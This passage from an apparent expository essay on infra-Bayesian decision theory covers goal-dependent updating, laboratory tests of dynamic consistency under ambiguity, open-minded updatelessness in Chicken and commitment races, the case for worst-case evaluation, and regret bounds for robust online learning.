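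Machina's idea that an agent consumes the risks it bears suits a person who feels relief or disappointment at how a risk turned out. It suits the coin agent less well, since that agent's utility is just its payoff and it consumed nothing when the coin did not land tails. If bearing a risk did affect the agent's utility, the effect would belong in the description of the outcomes, which is Hammond's usual reply. The case for counting the other branch therefore depends on whether the agent was right to want the hedge at the start.

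### Beliefs that depend on goals

Even someone who accepts that ruled-out branches should affect choices might not want them to affect beliefs. Standard decision theory keeps beliefs and desires separate. If two agents start with the same precise probabilities and see the same evidence, they end up with the same probabilities, whatever each wants. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't keep beliefs and desires separate, because the agent needs its utility function and its behaviour on the ruled-out branch to calculate the offsets.

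Suppose a colleague starts with the coin agent's hypotheses, plays for the same payoffs on heads, and also sees heads. The only difference is that the colleague would have received 0.5 on tails under either rule. After normalization, the coin agent has an offset of 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS, while the colleague has no offset for either.

Suppose that, instead of naming a face, each agent can choose between two tickets. The first pays 1 if the rule is COPY, and the second pays 1 if it is REVERSE HEADS. The coin agent scores the first ticket at 0 and the second at 0.5, while the colleague scores both at 0. The coin agent prefers the second ticket because its policy would have earned less on tails under REVERSE HEADS. An observer might instead infer that the coin agent considers REVERSE HEADS more likely, even though both agents have the same hypotheses and evidence.

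The size of a bet can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose each agent has 0.5 and can stake any part of it at even odds on REVERSE HEADS. The colleague stakes nothing, while the coin agent stakes 0.25, which makes its score 0.75 under both rules. Kosoy pointed out that with a plain credal set and utility linear in money, an agent offered a single bet can always do best by staking either as much as it can or nothing. With a more general infradistribution, the best stake can be in between. The coin agent's intermediate stake comes from the payoffs on a branch that didn't happen, although such a stake usually suggests moderate confidence or a dislike of risk.

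The "probability" that Diffractor and Kosoy give an event, K in the update formula, also depends on what is paid if the event doesn't happen. In Siniscalchi's urn, green's "probability" is 0 if the other colours pay nothing and 2/3 if they pay 1. These are the lowest and highest chances of green that the agent allows. K measures how much is at stake on green, not how often a green ball will come up.

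The scale of an a-measure has a similar interpretation. One can read it as how much the agent now cares about that hypothesis, though "cares" is slightly misleading because the agent still values a good outcome under that hypothesis as much as before. At a scale of 0.01, the agent's present choice affects the outcome in only 1% of the cases that the hypothesis described at the start.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether something about reality should determine an agent's set of a-measures, since otherwise one could pick whatever set rationalizes the agent's behaviour. Kosoy answered that a credal set is a claim about the world, which is correct if the true distribution is in the set. If it isn't, the set provides no guarantee. With a more general infradistribution, the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution. Kosoy compared an infradistribution to a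 fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree.

This answer is reasonable for the hypotheses an agent starts with, but less so for its state after an update. After heads, the coin agent assigns a score of 0.5 to saying "tails", but it will earn 0 if the rule is COPY. The score includes the value of a branch that can no longer happen, so it is neither a forecast of what the agent will earn nor a lower bound on it.

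Kosoy also reports an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, an agent can pursue almost any kind of guarantee by optimizing for a suitable infra-Bayesian hypothesis. This helps a designer who knows what guarantee the agent should have. It also means that a hypothesis may express what the designer wants from a policy rather than what they believe about the world.

The coin agent can still share some of what it knows. The colleague can use the statements "the rule is COPY or REVERSE HEADS" and "the coin landed heads", since each is either true or false. It can't use the coin agent's offsets, because they contain the coin agent's payoffs. Sending the measures without the offsets wouldn't help either. Each hypothesis leaves a measure of 0.5 on heads, which gives no information about what would have happened on tails. The colleague needs the original hypotheses to calculate its own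 offsets.

An agent that wants to report its beliefs must therefore store those hypotheses along with its observations. An updateless agent stores the same things, so a-measures lose much of their advantage as a compact record. But others could check and use the report, whatever their goals.

### What people do when a branch is ruled out

Economists have tested whether people keep to their plans or look only forward. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, found that more subjects looked only forward than kept to their plans, and that this gap was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Their 2009 working paper of the same title gives the details, though its figures differ slightly from the published ones.

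The experimenters in Mannheim showed subjects a bucket with 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportion. Each winning bet paid €4. Subjects chose between "yellow" and "blue", and between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". They then made both choices again for the case where they learned that the drawn ball was not green.

An ambiguity-averse subject first picks "yellow" and "blue or green", because the chances of winning those bets are known. Once green is ruled out, both questions become a choice between yellow and blue. A forward-looking subject gives the same answer to both, while a dynamically consistent one still bets on yellow in one question and on blue in the other. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects, 35 were forward-looking, 6 were dynamically consistent and 5 were neither. About 83% of the forward-looking subjects then chose yellow, in line with prior-by-prior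 updating. Maximum-likelihood updating would have favoured blue, because the news is most likely if the bucket contains no green balls.

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) used a design closer to the coin example. A bag contained 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each colour had as many odd-numbered cards as even-numbered ones. Subjects picked one colour for odd cards and one for even cards, which could be the same, and won €10 if the card drawn matched. Picking blue for odd and yellow for even gave a 67/200 chance of winning, whatever the proportions, while picking red for both gave a 66/200 chance.

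The experimenters then revealed whether the winning card was odd or even and let subjects choose again. The hedge works only while both cases are possible. After learning that the card is odd, a subject who keeps to the plan is left with a bet on blue, whose chance is unknown, while red still has a known chance of 33/100.

| | Mannheim, 2008 | Rotterdam, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects analysed | 84 | 157 |
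| Forward-looking | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| Dynamically consistent | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Forward-looking, among the ambiguity-averse | 76% | 74% |
| Dynamically consistent, among the ambiguity-averse | 13% | 53% |

The Rotterdam figures for dynamic consistency are higher mainly because 43 subjects picked red for both odd and even cards. Most of them could then stay with red without conflict. If these subjects don't count as dynamically consistent, the overall share falls to 38.9%. Among the ambiguity-averse subjects who chose the hedge, 17 switched to red after the announcement and only 4 kept their original colour.

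These results support the LessWrong reader in one respect, since the view that a ruled-out branch no longer matters is common, at least among students in a laboratory. But the experiments can't show that this view is correct, and several features of their designs make the choices hard to interpret.

In Rotterdam, a mistake cost about 5 cents on average. Subjects also made their plans without knowing that they would get to choose again, so they had no reason to consider whether they would keep to a plan, or to pay to bind themselves. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* classified subjects by how they plan and found that, among those who weren't neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. Many people who change their minds may therefore foresee the change and plan around it.

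Some inconsistency may be unrelated to ambiguity aversion. In Rotterdam, 21% of the ambiguity-neutral subjects violated dynamic consistency too. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, suggests that people may change their best guess about an urn when they learn something about a draw. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. If they learn that the drawn ball isn't green, they may suspect that the urn has more blue balls than green ones, and so prefer blue. A precise agent would stay indifferent, because its probabilities for the draw already account for every possible mix. But the person is responding to evidence about the urn, not deciding that a ruled-out payoff no longer matters.

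A better test of what is rational would be whether people regret a choice after someone explains the problem to them, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion. The experimenters could show the subjects who switched to red that their two choices conflict, and ask which one they would change. Some might regret the switch, which would support keeping to the plan. Others might regret the original hedge, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein would expect, or see nothing wrong with either choice, as Siniscalchi would allow.

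## What is lost by staying bound to the starting hypotheses

Infra-Bayesian and updateless agents both judge their choices from their starting point of view. The argument that they gain nothing by becoming precise therefore assumed that their hypotheses stay fixed. But real agents think of possibilities they had missed, finish calculations they had put off, and may decide that they chose their first hypotheses badly.

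Suppose the coin agent cannot randomize and has just seen heads. It now thinks for the first time of a third reward rule, ALWAYS HEADS, which gives a reward of 1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", whichever face the coin shows.

| Word on heads | Word on tails | Under COPY | Under REVERSE HEADS | Under ALWAYS HEADS | Old guarantee | New guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
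| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent adds the new rule to its credal set, its old plan's guaranteed score falls from 0.5 to 0, and it should now say "heads". It could instead give ALWAYS HEADS a prior weight and keep its Knightian uncertainty about the other two rules. At a weight of 5%, always saying "tails" scores 0.475 and no other policy scores above 0.2875, so the agent keeps to its plan. It would change its answer only if the weight were above 20%.

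Neither design settles which of these the agent should do, because both start from a given set of hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent may also lack the information it needs to calculate the offset for the new rule. The offset depends on what the agent would have said on tails, and an agent that kept only its a-measures has no record of that.

### Changing one's mind by thinking longer

Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* sets out a view that Richard Jeffrey began to develop in the 1950s. On the standard account, which Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism, an agent changes its beliefs only when it observes something. It then becomes certain of what it observed and keeps its probabilities conditional on that observation unchanged. Together these assumptions give Bayes' rule. Radical probabilism drops them and requires only that the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability at any one time.

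A well-known argument for Bayes' rule is that a bookmaker can offer bets to an agent that updates in any other way and be sure to profit. Demski objects that this works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update. The argument therefore shows that an agent that can predict its own updates should follow Bayes' rule, or a slight generalization of it for uncertain evidence. If the agent glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red, for example, its new probability for any claim A is

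0.8 × P(A given red) + 0.2 × P(A given not red).

But an agent can't always predict its updates. Someone who reads a convincing proof of a startling theorem may have to think for a while before knowing what to believe. Demski is mainly interested in such cases, where an agent reaches better conclusions by thinking longer, without observing anything new.

Radical probabilists still require an agent's beliefs to settle eventually. Suppose an agent's probability for some claim keeps moving above and below one half. A bookmaker can get the agent to bet against the claim at even odds when the probability is below one half, then wait until it rises above one half, when the agent will pay a small fee to cancel the bet. The bookmaker can repeat this forever.

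Bayesian agents can fail this requirement. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that a coin lands heads one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss will move the agent's probabilities for the two hypotheses from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3. An infra-Bayesian agent could use a single hypothesis that allows any probability of heads from 1/3 to 2/3. That hypothesis is true of the fair coin, so the agent can rely on its guarantee without deciding between the two biases.

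Radical probabilism is harder to reconcile with the infra-Bayesian update, which requires the agent to follow a fixed rule. Kosoy responds by treating the results of computations as evidence. In what Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent can run programs and observe their output. The output may change the agent's beliefs about the outside world in ways that no outside observation explains, but the usual update rule still applies if the output also counts as an observation.

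For example, suppose the organizer of the coin game chose COPY if a very large number was prime, and REVERSE HEADS otherwise. The agent knows this and will have time to test the number after it sees the coin, so its policy can include an answer for each test result. If the coin shows heads, the agent says "heads" if the number is prime and "tails" if it isn't. If the coin shows tails, it always says "tails". This policy earns 1 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so the guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The test can change what the agent says without making it depart from its policy, because the policy already covers both results.

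Demski replied that people also change their minds in ways they can't trace to any evidence, as when someone sleeps on a problem and wakes with a firmer opinion, and that a theory of rational belief should allow for this even when nobody can specify the hidden evidence. Another participant questioned whether the benefits of dynamic consistency outweigh its drawbacks for an agent that makes fundamental changes to its model of the world. Arguments about losing money to a bookmaker depend on the agent returning to a situation much like its starting one, which such an agent may never do.

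Kosoy accepts that an earlier self sometimes has reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own. In those cases it has no motive to bind its later self, so changing the plan doesn't make the agent reflectively unstable. But it is hard to tell good changes of mind from bad ones in advance. An earlier self that trusted whatever it later believed would also have to trust beliefs caused by manipulation or a hardware fault.

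### The driver who never swerves

An agent may think of a new hypothesis after committing to a policy. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call the agent closed-minded if it keeps the policy and open-minded if it reconsiders. They compare the two kinds of agent in a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

Alice plays chicken against a predictor that knows how she will respond to each of its moves. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if it knows Alice would never swerve, and keeps going if it knows she would give way. Alice therefore gets 0 if she never swerves and −1 if she gives way.

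There might also be "crazy" predictors that never swerve. If the prior probability of meeting one is p, a policy of never swerving is worth −10p and a policy of giving way is worth −1, so Alice should give way if p is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never considered crazy predictors and has committed to never swerving. She sees the predictor keep going and realizes it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going too, and crashes if the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the best policy for that prior. If that probability is 20%, giving way is worth −1 and never swerving is worth −2, so she swerves. She remains updateless, because what she saw prompts her to revise her prior, but she doesn't treat it as evidence about which predictor she faces.

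An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If it knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can keep going to make her think of them. She then gets −1, even though the predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that an open-minded agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They would accept some exploitation, because an agent that endorses its new prior has no good reason to follow a policy that is worse by that prior.

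A worst-case agent would give way more readily. If it thinks p could be anything from a to b, never swerving guarantees −10b, so only b matters. An agent that has only just thought of crazy predictors may have little basis for setting b below 10%.

The agent also has to decide how the new hypothesis affects its old ones. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. Macé and colleagues report the objection that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, ALWAYS HEADS is a simple rule that ignores the coin. If thinking of it makes the agent suspect that the organizer likes simple rules, REVERSE HEADS should lose more credibility than COPY.

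*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also defends open-mindedness. It begins with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega makes repeated requests based on the same coin toss. With the original payoffs, each request to pay $100 on tails adds $4,950 to the expected value of a paying policy, as judged before the toss. An agent that never reconsiders would therefore pay every time, even though it learned on the first visit that the coin had landed tails.

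Open-mindedness is not always reflectively stable either. Macé and colleagues give three reasons an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded might take more computation, or the agent might expect to acquire beliefs or values it doesn't now endorse. Others might also respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for instance because its policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective threat. The assumptions behind the successor test rule out all three.

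### Committing before thinking

A critic of updatelessness on the AI Alignment Forum argues that open-mindedness doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that an agent has to give up either knowledge or bargaining power. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Before the agent calculates the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, and it wants to be an agent that pays. If it calculates the digit and updates on the result, it will refuse to pay. An agent that foresees this has a reason not to do the calculation, even if knowing the digit would be useful elsewhere.

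A properly updateless agent that has finished choosing its policy can learn anything safely, because its policy is already to pay regardless of the digit. But an agent that is still choosing has to think about how others will behave, and doing so can teach it facts it would rather not act on. If it then decides which facts to ignore, that decision also depends on what it has learned.

In Chicken, this can lead to a commitment race, in which each driver wants to commit to going straight before the other does. Further thought might reveal that the other has already committed, so each has a reason to stop thinking and commit immediately. If both commit, they crash. The critic concludes that someone has to decide what each agent will update on, and doubts that advanced AI systems would all settle on the same answer.

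Worst-case evaluation makes an agent less likely to join the race. If its hypotheses include an opponent that has already committed, committing guarantees only −10, while waiting and giving way guarantees −1. The agent therefore waits, and an opponent that knows this can exploit it every time.

### Why the worst case?

An agent that gives way to every determined opponent seems too cautious, and some readers of the infra-Bayesian work think the worst-case rule is arbitrary. One pointed out that an agent could handle Newcomb's problem just as well by assuming the best case and replacing Nirvana with an infinite punishment for wrong predictions. Another observed that anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses plans by how well they turn out in that event. A third imagined an agent that understood all of physics except one particle, which it would treat as an enemy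 and might go to great lengths to defend itself against.

Kosoy defends the worst-case rule on the grounds that it provides guarantees. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses and the agent can learn this, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case provides no such guarantee. Diffractor and Vanessa add that an agent that faces no adversary will do better than its guarantee.

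Kosoy answers the charge of excessive caution by arguing that the agent takes the minimum only within each hypothesis and still has a prior over the hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis can set an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn to rely on that hypothesis.

For example, suppose the agent will see 1,000 bits and, before each one, may bet 1 unit at even odds that it will be a 1. One hypothesis, with a prior weight of 90%, allows any sequence. Under the other, with a weight of 10%, each bit is a 1 with probability at least 0.7. A single bet scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.86, so the agent would decline it. But over the whole series, it can adopt a policy of betting every time and stopping for good if it falls 20 units behind. The agent then loses at most 20 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, it almost never falls that far behind and gains at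 least about 400 on average. The policy scores about 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 400 = 22, so the agent starts betting.

If the agent had Knightian uncertainty between the two hypotheses, the same policy would guarantee only −20, and the agent would never bet. The reply to the charge of pessimism therefore depends on the weights. An agent will be overcautious if its designer leaves too much unweighted, but giving everything a weight makes it a precise agent, with a single probability distribution.

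The charge of arbitrariness is stronger, because other cautious rules exist. One such rule scores a policy by its largest shortfall from the best policy under each hypothesis. With the coin and trusted randomness, an agent using this rule plans to mix 50/50 on heads, and it chooses the same mixture after seeing heads. It never rejects its plan because saying "tails" on tails is best under both reward rules, which leaves no shortfall on that branch. With other payoffs, the shortfalls there could differ between hypotheses and cause the same conflict. The plan also guarantees only 0.5, compared with 0.625 for the 3/4 mixture. Kosoy notes that one can rewrite this rule as worst-case choice if the hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function.

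### Caution at the levers

The experiments by Aryal and colleagues give some idea of what the agent loses through this caution. In the one where each lever's chance of paying may change every round, the infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second lever even after a long run in which the first had paid more often. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and then lower its chance of paying once the agent switched.

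If there is no adversary and the chances stay at 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, the agent loses 0.3 per pull on average, or 300 over 1,000 pulls, and never discovers its mistake. But this agent has only one hypothesis, under which past results reveal nothing about the next round. If it also had a hypothesis that the first lever always has at least a 60% chance of paying, and gave that hypothesis enough prior weight, it could test the first lever as it tested the bits. The agent therefore fails to learn because of its starting hypotheses, and worst-case evaluation alone doesn't explain the failure.

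In the other experiment, the better lever may carry a hidden risk of losing 1,000. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that expected safety. Thompson sampling, which chooses levers by random draws from the agent's beliefs, lowered the misinformed Bayesian agent's median regret only from 609.6 to 595.2. In the worst 5% of runs, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 144 or more, compared with 960 for the misinformed greedy agent.

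In a safe world, the levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret on average. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equal to 99 such pulls, and its 95th percentile was 40, equal to 100. The risky-world figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped lever. Each pull of that lever would then add 9.6 to regret on average, which is also the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret when most worlds are risky. The agent apparently works out almost at once which lever gives the higher reward, then avoids it because any trap would be on that lever.

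This caution is worthwhile if the chance of a risky world is high enough. For an agent that knows which lever is better, the break-even point is 4%, since 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.04 × 9.6. When only 1% of worlds are risky, pulling the better lever gains 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01 × 9.6 = 0.3 per pull on average, or 30 over a run. The infra-Bayesian agent gives this up because it has Knightian uncertainty about the risk. If its designer could confidently put an upper limit of 3% on the risk, the agent would pull the better lever. The experiment therefore favours Knightian uncertainty only when nobody can set such a limit.

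### What regret bounds say about learning

An agent with a richer set of hypotheses can learn much more. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how quickly it can do so (Appel writes on LessWrong as Diffractor). In each round, the agent chooses an action, makes an observation and collects a reward. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set to every action, and nature may draw from a different member each round, even in response to what the agent has done before. Let V be the highest expected reward that any action guarantees in one round under M. The agent's regret over T rounds is then

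T × V − its expected total reward,

for the worst behaviour of nature that M allows.

Suppose the agent in the repeated coin game chooses a policy for each new toss, with trusted randomness, and has three hypotheses. Under the first, COPY applies every time. Under the second, REVERSE HEADS does. The third allows either rule on any toss. Their guarantees are 1, 0.75 and 0.625 per toss. If COPY applies every time, the first and third hypotheses are both true, and an agent with low regret under every true hypothesis must earn close to 1 per toss. The third hypothesis only sets a minimum in case the first two are false. This requirement is the best answer to the charge of pessimism, because an agent that meets it takes advantage of a favorable environment whenever one of its hypotheses describes that environment.

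Appel and Kosoy prove that, in two broad classes of problems, regret need grow only roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T. At that rate, average regret per round falls to a tenth when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. For one class, decision processes with finitely many states and actions, the best earlier bound grew as T to the power of 2/3. Ignoring other factors, the earlier bound is 10,000 after a million rounds and the new one is 1,000.

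Their algorithm uses an idea from logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, which Demski regards as a form of radical probabilism. It runs an imaginary prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. If the market's odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep making money. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which limits how long this can continue. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates reward. But the market predicts only observations, so it gives the agent no guidance on unfinished calculations.

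The bounds apply only if at least one hypothesis is true. A partial description of the world is much more likely to be true than a complete one, but an agent that never thought of ALWAYS HEADS has no guarantee if that is the rule. The agent also gets a fresh start each round, so no mistake can ruin its future. An agent that plays the coin game once, with a single sealed envelope, has no earlier rounds to learn from.

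Like the lever experiments, these results don't test dynamic consistency. When a round has several steps, the agent chooses its whole policy for that round at the start, as an updateless agent would, so it never has to decide partway through whether to keep to its plan.

An earlier essay, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", but suggested that infra-Bayesianism might help lead to better ones. It also expressed doubt that results about ideal agents will reveal much about the first powerful AI systems, which may be no closer to ideal reasoners than Napoleon was.

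Computation is a further obstacle, and Appel and Kosoy don't analyze how long their algorithms would take to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a case where the actions and outcomes each form a ball and every hypothesis consists of linear constraints. Its regret also grows roughly as the square root of T. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm to solve it in general.

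The difficulty there is in planning, since even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't quickly find the action with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning is easy but learning is hard. They leave open whether fast algorithms exist for the broader problems that Appel and Kosoy study.
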